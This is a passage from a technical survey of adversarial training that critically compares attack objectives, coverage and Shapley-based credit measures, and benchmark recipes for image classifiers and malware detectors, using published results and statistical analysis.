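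Robey and colleagues also work through a complete inner problem. A linear classifier with inputs x₁ and x₂ gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The original point, (0, −1), belongs to the first class and has scores of 1, 0 and 0. The attack may move the point by a distance of up to 0.8.

- Maximising cross-entropy moves the point straight up to (0, −0.2). The scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right.
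- Maximising the third class's lead over the first moves the point diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43). The scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the classifier is wrong.

The cross-entropy is about 0.97 at the first point and 0.92 at the second, so the attack chooses the first and misses the adversarial example at the second, even though it has solved its inner maximisation perfectly. A measure of convergence such as FOSC, adapted to this kind of budget, would not detect this failure.

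The objection does not apply with two classes, however, because cross-entropy then rises whenever the wrong class's lead does. With K classes, a correctly predicted class has a probability of at least 1/K, so a loss above ln K always means an error. If the highest possible loss is below ln 2, the correct class keeps more than half the probability and no adversarial example exists. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, perfectly maximising cross-entropy can therefore miss an adversarial example only for images whose highest possible loss is between 0.69 (ln 2) and 2.30 (ln 10). The loss can grow arbitrarily large without causing an error, as Robey and colleagues write, but only if the number of classes also grows.

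### Attacking the margin instead

Robey and colleagues propose to let the attack and the model pursue different goals. The attack maximises the lead of a wrong class j over the correct class y:

$$M_j(\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)$$

Here f_j is the model's raw score for class j. If any allowed change makes any M_j positive, the model misclassifies the changed image. If the highest M_j over all allowed changes and wrong classes is negative, no adversarial example exists. Maximising the lead M_j is therefore equivalent to looking for an error, whereas maximising cross-entropy is not. The model still trains by minimising cross-entropy on the example found, so the attack's gain no longer equals the model's loss and the game is not zero-sum.

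BETA (best targeted attack) runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the example with the largest lead. The equivalence holds only if the searches find the true maxima. In practice, the searches follow gradients and can miss those maxima, as any other attack can.

BETA works well as a test attack. On nine leading models from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time on average. But the targeted version of Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, did as well or slightly better on all nine with the same number of steps. Attacking score differences class by class was already good testing practice, and the paper gives a reason for it.

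Its value as a training attack is harder to establish. Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested two versions of each, the one that did best on validation images and the last one. They tested with five attacks, including FGSM, PGD, BETA and Auto-PGD. The table shows each network's lowest accuracy, which is the tightest upper bound these attacks give on its robust accuracy.

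| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best version | Lowest accuracy under attack, best version | Lowest accuracy under attack, last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Ten-step BETA is 0.7 points more robust than PGD-10 if training stops at the right time, and 4.7 points more robust if training runs to the end. The PGD-trained network suffers from robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while it keeps rising on training images. The BETA-trained networks lose almost none of their robust accuracy on test images. Avoiding this drop is a practical advantage, but early stopping gives PGD most of it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*,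 a later thesis (Robey, 2025), still describes the method's robustness as "competitive", which fits these figures.

BETA also needs much more computation. On CIFAR-10, ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes, plus the weight update, take 91 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 11 for PGD-10. Five-step BETA still takes 46, and its best network is 2.2 points less robust than PGD-10's, though it has higher clean accuracy.

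The baseline is also weak. Pang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with PGD and reached 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than any network in the table scored under its hardest test. They used a different training recipe, so their result does not show which of the two attacks is better, but it suggests that the recipe matters more here than the attack's objective.

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the use of cross-entropy in the inner problem. Their experiment cannot show that the objective is the cause, because BETA changes the objective and also runs nine searches per image instead of one. Running nine cross-entropy searches per image and keeping the most harmful result would separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra searches.

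The margin-loss experiment by Gowal and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the objective, because it used a single search with either loss. Training on the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by two points under the strongest tests, which shows that an objective closer to the actual error can make an attack less useful for training. The result does not refute BETA, because Gowal's attack could change its target class from step to step, whereas BETA follows each class to the end.

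## Counting variants covered and crediting individual examples

FOSC and the alignment measures are based on how an attack searches around one input. Other measures cover everything an attack produces over a training run, either by counting the different examples or by estimating how much each one contributed to the finished model. Researchers have tried counting examples for malware detectors and estimating each example's contribution for handwritten digits.

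### The variants of a malicious file

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognise malicious Windows programs. The programs in their data used m = 22,761 different API calls, which are requests to the operating system. Each network's input is a list of m zeros and ones, with a 1 for every call the program contains.

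Attacks on images are limited by a budget ε, but here the altered program must still work. Removing a call could break it, so the attack may only turn zeros into ones. If k of a file's m binary features are already 1, each of the other m − k can change or stay 0, so the file has 2^(m−k) functional variants, including the original. With three features, [1,0,0] has four variants: [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. [0,1,1] has two, itself and [1,1,1].

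During training, the attack looks for a variant of each malicious file with a high loss, and the detector trains on that variant instead of the original. Benign files stay unaltered, because their authors have no reason to disguise them. Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four training attacks, all guided by the gradient of the loss:

- Deterministic rounding lets features take values between 0 and 1 during the search, then rounds them with a fixed threshold.
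- Randomised rounding searches in the same way but draws a random threshold for each feature, so one search can end at many different variants.
- Bit gradient ascent uses only zeros and ones. It can change several features per step, and it keeps the variant with the highest loss among those it visits.
- Bit coordinate ascent does the same but changes one feature per step.

### The blind spots covering number

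Al-Dujaili and colleagues call regions without training examples "blind spots", and they proposed to measure how much of this space an attack A fills:

$$N_{BS}(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y\,|S_A(x)|}{2^{m-k}}\right]$$

Here |S_A(x)| is the number of different variants of file x that the attack produced during training, and y is 1 for malicious files and 0 for benign ones. An attack that produced two of the four variants of [1,0,0] scores 0.5 on that file. The reasoning is that training on more variants searches more thoroughly for the worst one, so a higher score should mean a more robust detector.

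The formula is useless for real files. A file with 100 API calls has 2^22,661 variants, a number with 6,822 digits. Training used one variant of each file per epoch for 150 epochs, so every attack scores practically zero. The formula also weights files oddly. Each extra call in the original file halves the denominator, so if an attack finds equally many variants of two files, one with 120 calls counts about a million times as much as one with 100. The average would mostly reflect the few files with the most calls.

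Al-Dujaili and colleagues therefore reported a different ratio, the number of distinct malicious inputs seen in training divided by the number of original malicious files. They counted the inputs with a Bloom filter, a compact record that sometimes registers a new item as already seen, so the count may be slightly low. Ordinary training scores 1.0, and the maximum is about 150. They present the ratio as an approximation of the covering number, but it measures how varied the training inputs were, not what share of the possible variants they made up. Its practical advantage is that it updates after every training step and needs no test attack.

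### Did coverage predict robustness?

They tested each detector on 3,800 malicious files, using all four training attacks and an older one by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the detector's "benign" output instead of its loss. They also trained a detector on this older attack. The evasion rate is the share of malicious files the detector labels benign. The table gives the mean and highest evasion rates over the five attacks, along with the share of benign files each detector wrongly flags.

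| Training attack | Coverage | Mean evasion | Highest evasion | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised rounding | 4.0 | 12.1% | 35.0% | 11.8% |
| Bit gradient ascent | 3.5 | 28.9% | 68.4% | 8.2% |
| Deterministic rounding | 2.6 | 32.3% | 99.2% | 9.6% |
| Grosse's method | 1.6 | 41.2% | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 1.0 | 79.5% | 99.5% | 9.1% |
| None | 1.0 | 88.1% | 99.7% | 8.2% |

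Mean evasion rises steadily as coverage falls, which supports the idea, but the highest evasion rates do not follow the same order. Deterministic rounding has more coverage than Grosse's method, yet one attack evades its detector almost every time.

The order of the means also depends on the choice of test attacks. Without Grosse's attack, mean evasion is 15.6% for deterministic rounding and 19.0% for bit gradient ascent, so their order reverses. Coverage identified the best and worst attacks, but with six detectors and no repeated runs, it is weak evidence about the attacks in between.

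Bit coordinate ascent shows that an attack can be useful without adding variety. The detector trained on it got no more distinct inputs, to one decimal place, than an ordinary detector. This training cut the attack's own evasion rate from 41.7% to 7.9%, but gave almost no protection against the other four attacks, which still succeeded at least 91.8% of the time.

The false alarms complicate the result for randomised rounding. A detector that flags every file can never be evaded, so some of this detector's robustness may come from flagging more files. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that adding features can make malicious files look like benign ones, so a detector trained on them also flags real benign files. But training with bit gradient ascent gives nearly as much coverage as randomised rounding, with no more false alarms than ordinary training. The position of the variants relative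 to benign files therefore matters, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture it.

A stronger test gave a much less favourable result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) trained an Android malware detector with randomised rounding, and their attack evaded it 99.45% of the time when it could change any number of features.

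### Variety without danger

The count is easy to inflate. Suppose an attack ignores the loss and picks a functional variant of each file at random. There are so many variants that it would almost never pick the same one twice, so its coverage would be close to the maximum of 150. But a random variant turns on about half of the missing features, so the detector would mostly learn that files with more than 11,000 API calls are malicious. This would be little help against an attacker who adds a few well-chosen calls.

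The same four researchers looked for better signs of robustness in a follow-up, *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018). They first plotted the loss of a single malicious file over the steps of an attack. Every training attack reached a high loss on the ordinary detector and a much lower loss on the detector trained with that attack. This check has the same weakness as testing a detector with the attack used to train it, and bit coordinate ascent passes it.

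They then ran all four attacks on one file from 200 additional random starting points. The losses stayed near zero for three of the trained detectors, while the one trained with bit coordinate ascent resisted only its own attack. This test exposes that detector's weakness, but results on one file are weak evidence about a whole test set. For example, the detector trained with deterministic rounding looked safe on this file, but bit coordinate ascent evaded it on 27.4% of the test files.

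Huang and colleagues also examined the loss landscape, which shows how the loss changes as the model's weights shift in two random directions. In ordinary training, some researchers associate a flat landscape with good performance on new data. When the landscape included examples from all four attacks, it was flat for the three more robust detectors and chaotic for the one trained with bit coordinate ascent. With examples from the training attack alone, the results were unclear. The paper describes the landscape for bit coordinate ascent as slightly bumpy in one passage and flat in another. Flatness also could not be used to rank the three more robust detectors.

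Huang and colleagues' last tool was a decision map, a two-dimensional picture that places similar files near each other and shades each area by how benign the detector rates it. On each detector's map, they marked the variants generated by the attack used to train it. About one variant lay near the class boundary for randomised rounding, three for bit gradient ascent and seven for deterministic rounding. For bit coordinate ascent, variants lay inside areas that the detector classified as benign. The researchers concluded that the position of variants relative to the boundary is more informative about robustness than the loss landscape.

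The count lacks this information, but they read it by eye from a map that distorts distances. The ranking they compared it with also places bit gradient ascent above deterministic rounding, and the order of those two depends on Grosse's attack.

### Robustness without coverage

A detector can resist every functional variant without training on any of them. Suppose its malware score can never fall when a file gains a feature. If such a detector flags [1,0,0], it must also flag the other three variants. The original file then always has the highest loss, so a perfect inner maximisation would return it every time and have a coverage of 1.0, the same as ordinary training.

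Such detectors are called monotone. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, made a neural network monotone by forbidding negative weights. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested several monotone detectors on Android apps with five attacks that add features, and none of the attacks succeeded.

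Monotone detectors are worse at detecting ordinary malware because they cannot treat any feature as a sign that a file is harmless. Herzog and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. Forbidding negative weights in a standard network lowered its F1 from 37.5% to 13.1%. Their own design, MalSets, lost less, scoring 38.4% with the monotone part and 48.1% without it. The guarantee covers only attacks that add features.

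Monotone detectors do not show that variety is useless in adversarial training, only that coverage is unnecessary when the model's structure already rules out the attack. For models without such a guarantee, researchers still use variety as an explanation. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, found that detectors trained on a more varied attack were also more robust to an attack they had not trained on, and attributed this to better coverage, but they did not measure coverage itself. (Research on language models has a similar interest in the diversity of attack prompts.)

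### Crediting each example: the Shapley value

Coverage gives every new variant the same credit. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, instead gives each training example credit for what it adds to the model. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, define it for a training set I of N examples as

$$s_i=\frac1N\sum_{S\subseteq I\setminus\{i\}}\binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

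U(S), the utility of the subset S, is the test performance of a model trained only on S. The term in square brackets is the improvement from adding example i. Adding the examples in every possible order and averaging the improvement when i is added gives the same value.

In a hypothetical case, A is a clean image, B is an adversarial example, and C is a near copy of B. Robust accuracy is 0% with no training data, 30% with A alone, and 10% with B, C or both but without A. It is 50% with A and at least one of B and C. The table shows how many points of robust accuracy each example adds when it is added to the training set.

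| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 36.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The three values add up to the full 50 points, apart from rounding. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one example from the full set and measures the loss in performance. It gives B and C no credit because either can replace the other, even though removing both would lower performance by 20 points. Counting distinct variants gives too much credit instead, because it treats the near copy as a second full contribution.

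### Adversarial digits and the choice of test

Jia and colleagues applied the Shapley value to adversarial training with logistic regression on MNIST digits. One training set mixed clean images with FGSM examples. Another mixed clean images with examples from the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error. They defined utility as the negative of the loss on a test set, and varied the share of adversarial images in that set.

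As the share rose, the adversarial training examples became more valuable on average and the clean ones less valuable. Adversarial training examples were worth more when the adversarial test images came from the same attack.

The rise follows partly from the mathematics of Shapley values. They are additive, so if the utility is an average over test images, an example's value on a mixed test set is the weighted average of its values on the clean and adversarial parts. An example worth −1 on clean images and 5 on adversarial ones is worth 2 on an even mix. The experiment therefore establishes that adversarial training examples were worth more on adversarial test images than on clean ones. Given that, their value had to rise linearly with the share of adversarial images in the test set, apart from sampling and estimation error.

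The effect of matching attacks matters more for judging a training attack. An FGSM example has one value under an FGSM test and another under a CW test, just as the usual score U(A;B) depends on the test attack B. A misleading test therefore produces misleading credit. The ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues classified FGSM images better than clean ones because of label leaking, and Shapley values based on that test would give credit to the examples that caused this.

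The test in this experiment was also easier than a normal robustness test because it used a prepared set of adversarial images, whereas a real attacker would adapt to each newly trained model. Logistic regression is too simple for its loss surface to bend sharply around training images, so the experiment could not show how gradient masking affects the values.

### Small subsets and arbitrary choices

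The Shapley value gives the same total weight to every subset size, so about a tenth of each example's value comes from models trained on less than a tenth of the data. Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training can hurt robustness when data are scarce and improve it when there are more data. An adversarial example could therefore lower the accuracy of models trained on small subsets and raise the accuracy of those trained on large ones. The Shapley value would average the two effects, although only the large subsets resemble real training.

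Diehl and Wilson (2025) raise a related objection in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. Someone has to decide what a model trained on very few examples is worth, and there is often no standard answer. One data valuation package ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default. Diehl and Wilson show that reasonable choices of this kind can shift credit substantially between examples without changing the final model. Someone who wants to favour certain examples can search for settings that do so.

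### Shortcuts and their limits in deep networks

Computing exact Shapley values for N examples requires training a model on every subset, or 2^N models in all. The usual sampling method needs on the order of N² log N trainings, and a faster one by Jia and colleagues needs about N(log N)². For 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, the faster method reduces the number of trainings from about seven million to 48,000. That is still far too many for deep networks, where each adversarial training run takes a lot of compute.

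Valuing whole attacks instead of single examples would take less compute. With three training attacks, eight training runs cover every combination and give each attack an exact Shapley value under the chosen test. Random variation between runs would still affect that value. The runs would also show whether two attacks duplicate each other, which comparing each attack separately with a baseline cannot do.

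Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They take one trained model and estimate how its test loss would change if a training example z had slightly more or less weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z)=\sum_{v\in V}\nabla_\theta \ell(v)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

V is a set of validation examples, ℓ is the loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. A high score means that training on z tends to reduce the validation loss. If the score is computed only for the full training set, it approximates leave-one-out and would miss the shared contribution of B and C in the example above. Jia and colleagues found that such estimates correlated with Shapley values on a small dataset but did not reproduce them.

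Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, explain that for deep networks, H is also huge and may have no inverse, so programs have to alter it before inverting it. The change may be too small to make H invertible, or so large that it erases most of the information in H. In their test on a small neural network with 200 training points, 20 of them deliberately mislabelled, influence scores did not clearly separate the harmful points from the normal ones.

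Yang and colleagues got better results by leaving out H and multiplying the two gradients. This score separated the mislabelled points from the rest. To measure an example's effect on robustness, they use adversarial images as the validation set. They say the score indicates whether an example helps or harms, but may not recover the exact size of its influence. It can also fail when a model has not trained long enough, because the gradients are still unstable. In adversarial training, many of the attack's examples are made during that early period, against weights that soon change.

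## Same attack, different recipe: what controlled benchmarks show

The main objection to judging attacks by final robustness, the usual score, is that the comparison is fair only if the rest of the training recipe stays the same. New attacks often come with new recipes, so the attack may contribute little to a higher score.

To separate the effects of attack and recipe, let R(A,r,B) be the accuracy, under test attack B, of a model trained with attack A and recipe r. If a researcher compares A under a new recipe r with the baseline A₀ under an old recipe r₀, the difference is

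$$R(A,r,B)-R(A_0,r_0,B)=\big[R(A,r,B)-R(A_0,r,B)\big]+\big[R(A_0,r,B)-R(A_0,r_0,B)\big]$$

The left bracket is the gain from the attack, and the right bracket is what the baseline would have gained from the new recipe alone.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that training for too long does a lot of harm in adversarial training, though it rarely does much in ordinary training. The paper repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network with PGD-10 as it trained. Accuracy under this attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This effect is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it sets in gradually, and it also affects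 training with multi-step attacks.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

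These losses are larger than most differences between attacks. TRADES is the best example. Its inventors reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, and many researchers took this as a large improvement on PGD training. But the inventors' training run stopped one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they stopped PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and test attack, slightly more than the 56.6% reported for TRADES.

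Rice et al. (2020) concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on PGD training. Their detailed comparison is with TRADES, so the evidence for the other methods is less direct.

Using test accuracy to choose when to stop training gives a model an unfair advantage, but a small one here. On an 18-layer network, Rice and colleagues got 53.3% accuracy when they chose the stopping point this way, and 53.1% when they chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. They also tried several other remedies, including penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, but none did clearly better than early stopping. Early stopping with 500,000 extra images did clearly better, reaching 59.8%.

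### Weight decay can reverse a ranking

Early stopping explained only part of the improvement, because PGD training scored much higher in Rice and colleagues' runs than in the original paper even without it. Pang and colleagues looked for other causes by comparing the training settings of 21 published methods. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. The methods also used three values of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update.

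Pang and colleagues then trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD and changed only the weight decay. Increasing it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised accuracy from 49.45% to 56.60% under PGD-10 and from 46.43% to 52.19% under AutoAttack, gains of 7.15 and 5.76 points. Clean accuracy stayed at about 86%, so it would not have revealed the difference in robustness. For comparison, going from 2 attack steps to 16 added 3.6 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiment.

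Weight decay also affected the comparison between PGD and TRADES. The TRADES code used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The two setups also differed in the random start of the attack and the handling of batch normalisation. According to Pang and colleagues, such differences can change robust accuracy by about five points. They trained both methods with both values of weight decay, which gave these accuracies under AutoAttack:

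| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 points at the lower value and 1.6 at the higher. If only PGD gets the higher value, PGD leads by 1.25 points. In the formula above, the 3.47 points PGD gains from its better recipe outweigh the 2.22 points gained from TRADES. TRADES was therefore probably a real improvement, but a smaller one than its inventors' comparison suggested. Pang and colleagues don't report repeated runs for these figures.

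Other routine settings also affect robustness. On an 18-layer network, replacing the usual optimiser (stochastic gradient descent with momentum) with AdamW lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.1 points. Label smoothing added at most 0.7 points. Using a batch size of 512 instead of 128 lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy under PGD-10 by 6.4 points, but by only 1.1 points if the learning rate rose in proportion.

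### One recipe for 21 training methods

The obvious remedy is to train every method with the same recipe. Pan and Yao (2026) did this in *FastAT Benchmark* for 19 fast training methods and two versions of PGD training. They rewrote every method in one codebase and trained it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On each dataset, all methods use the same 18-layer architecture, and none may use extra or generated images.

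Every run lasts 100 epochs and uses the same optimiser, weight decay and learning-rate schedule. The program keeps the network that does best against PGD-10 on held-out validation images. Pan and Yao trained each method with three random seeds, tested the networks with several attacks and recorded training time and memory. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for nine of the methods, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

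| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 19.77% ± 0.16 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 10.20% ± 0.44 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 26.64% ± 0.13 | 19.88% ± 0.09 |
| GAT | 49.15% ± 0.15 | 22.06% ± 0.08 | 11.33% ± 0.06 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 18.79% ± 0.08 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 21.44% ± 0.23 | 17.04% ± 0.08 |
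| FGSM-RS | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 16.33% ± 0.67 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 16.62% ± 0.54 | 14.87% ± 3.77 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 21.21% ± 2.37 | 18.81% ± 0.21 |

FGSM-RS is the random-start FGSM of Wong and colleagues. LIET is a single-step method designed to remove label information from training. NuAT, GAT and ELLE are also single-step methods that each add a term to the training loss.

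### The effect of weight averaging

The two PGD rows use the same attack, but their CIFAR-10 scores differ by 6.2 points. The difference is weight averaging. After each batch, the program updates a running average w̄ of the current weights w:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

The average covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs here. Keeping it adds about 1% to the training time of PGD. It raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%.

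Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging uniformly to all methods so that it gave none an advantage. But they list PGD without averaging as a separate baseline, so this cannot be true of every method. The other methods probably used it. In a later paper, Pan describes the benchmark's plain FGSM result as rescued by averaging, which means at least this fast method used it.

The exception changes the benchmark's main result. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods beat PGD without averaging, one of them by just 0.01 points. None beats PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and on Tiny-ImageNet only LIET does, by 0.11 points. If the fast methods all had averaging, PGD with averaging is the fair baseline. LIET's result is still impressive, because it comes within half a point of that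 baseline on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the training time.

The gain of 6.2 points may also be specific to this recipe. The 18-layer network that Pang and colleagues trained with PGD and no averaging scored about four points higher under AutoAttack than the one in the benchmark. Their recipe lowers the learning rate in sudden steps, while the benchmark changes it smoothly. Rice and colleagues found that smoother schedules always gave lower peak robustness than a sudden drop. Averaging may therefore make up for a schedule that suits PGD poorly.

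### Changing the loss along with the attack

Even a uniform recipe does not isolate the attack's effect, because many methods also change the training loss. GradAlign, GAT and ELLE penalise irregular gradients or curvature. NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and altered images. Pan and Yao list FGSM-PGI among the methods that change the attack's starting point, but according to Pan it also has a penalty on outputs.

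Comparing plain FGSM, FGSM-RS, N-FGSM and PGD with averaging comes closest to isolating the effect of the attack. On CIFAR-10 they score 37.28%, 43.09%, 47.77% and 50.49%, and the order is the same on the other two datasets. With the loss held fixed, the choice of attack changes the score by up to 13 points, although much of this reflects how well each attack avoids collapse. PGD leads N-FGSM, the best of the three single-step attacks, by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and about one point on Tiny-ImageNet.

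N-AAER allows the opposite comparison because it adds a penalty aimed at abnormal adversarial examples to N-FGSM. The penalty does not help in the benchmark, where N-AAER scores 47.38% on CIFAR-10, 0.4 points less than N-FGSM, and 22.74% on CIFAR-100, 2.1 points less.

To separate the effect of the new attack from that of the new loss in methods such as NuAT, researchers would need to train four versions: one with the old attack and loss, one with only the new attack, one with only the new loss, and one with both. For most methods, the benchmark includes only the version with both, so the scores reflect the combined effect of the two changes.

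### Can half a point rank two attacks?

PGD with averaging leads LIET by 0.50 points on CIFAR-10, and both have a standard deviation of 0.15 over three runs. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{3}+\frac{0.15^2}{3}}\approx 0.12$$

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, from 0.16 to 0.84 points. It excludes zero, so the lead is probably not due to the random seeds.

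However, LIET and PGD are unusually stable. By the same calculation, three runs per method can establish a half-point gap only if the standard deviation is below about 0.22 points. On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 21 methods meet this condition, but N-FGSM, with a standard deviation of 0.41, does not. Reliably detecting a half-point gap between two methods with standard deviations of 0.4 points would take about 11 runs of each.

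Small gaps are less certain than this calculation implies, for two further reasons. Comparing 19 fast methods with PGD at this confidence level should produce about one false difference even if all of them are equally good. Varying the seed also measures only the randomness of training, since every network is tested on the same 10,000 images. If two networks' results differ on a tenth of these images, the choice of images alone adds a standard error of about 0.3 points to the difference.

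NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI, the three best fast methods on CIFAR-10, are within 0.21 points of one another, so their order means little. PGD's lead over LIET is more credible, but only for this recipe, because changing the weight decay moved PGD's score by more than ten times that lead.

ELLE's average of 32.46% ± 25.27 under AutoAttack probably includes a collapsed run, like the averages for random-start FGSM that Teymourian and colleagues reported. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give roughly these figures. ELLE's accuracy varied by only 3.46 points under PGD-10, the test the benchmark uses to choose which network to keep, so a bad run would have looked nearly normal there. FGSM-RS varies by 5.33 points under AutoAttack and 5.09 under PGD-10, so in its case the weaker PGD-10 test does reveal the problem. Publishing every run's score would be more informative than a mean and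 standard deviation.

### Success on one dataset only

NuAT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst on CIFAR-100, where it scores 14.41%, less than plain FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet it falls to 10.20%. GAT trails PGD with averaging by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.8 on CIFAR-100 and 8.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao write that the rankings broadly hold across datasets, which is true of LIET and N-FGSM but not of NuAT and GAT.

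The benchmark's table has no Tiny-ImageNet entry for N-AAER. Pan later listed that result as 8.74% ± 11.65, using the benchmark's released results, so the published table left out one of the worst failures.

Pan also includes results that likely explain NuAT's fall. A new method in that paper combines a penalty like NuAT's with a simpler one. At the strength that worked best on CIFAR-10, the method scored only 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet, in one run each. With a quarter of that strength, it averaged at least 26.10% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. NuAT may therefore have scored low because it needs different settings for harder datasets, not because its attack is worse there.

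### Accuracy for the time spent

A fast attack does not have to beat PGD to be useful. Pan and Yao therefore look for methods on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other method beats on both training time and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 there are five:

| Method | Training time | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 seconds | 48.64% |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 seconds | 49.44% |
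| LIET | 2,605 seconds | 49.99% |
| NuAT | 2,937 seconds | 50.10% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 seconds | 50.49% |

FGSM-RS-CS is random-start FGSM with an added technique for smoother convergence, and FGSM-UAP starts its attack from a perturbation that works on many images at once. PGD takes almost four times as long as FGSM-RS-CS and scores 1.85 points higher. LIET provides nearly three quarters of that gain and takes 13 minutes longer than FGSM-RS-CS.

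A method can be on the frontier without being a good choice. NuAT is there because it scores 0.11 points higher than LIET, a difference within random variation. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain FGSM is on the frontier because it is the fastest method, but it is only 54 seconds faster than N-FGSM in a run of more than two hours, and it is 3.9 points less accurate. PGD with averaging drops off the frontier there because LIET is slightly more accurate and takes 40% of the time.

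The timings are also rough. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same size, and the benchmark uses the same architecture for both, yet LIET took 2,605 seconds on one and 2,344 on the other. Small differences in time therefore deserve as much caution as small differences in accuracy.

The comparison fixes the number of epochs but not the training time. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing time might want to know how PGD does after 37 epochs, which take about as long as 100 epochs of LIET. Pan and Yao did not test this. Robust accuracy often peaks before the end of training, so the shorter run might hurt PGD less than the 63% cut in epochs suggests.

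### Data and scale at the top of the leaderboard

Public leaderboards control far fewer variables. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at a budget of 8/255, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reported that it was still first in June 2026, and a month later *VanillaBench* found no model on the list from after 2024.

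The leading model on RobustBench is a 94-layer Wide ResNet trained with 300 million generated images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The best model trained without extra or generated images has 58.09% robust accuracy, 15.6 points less than the leader.

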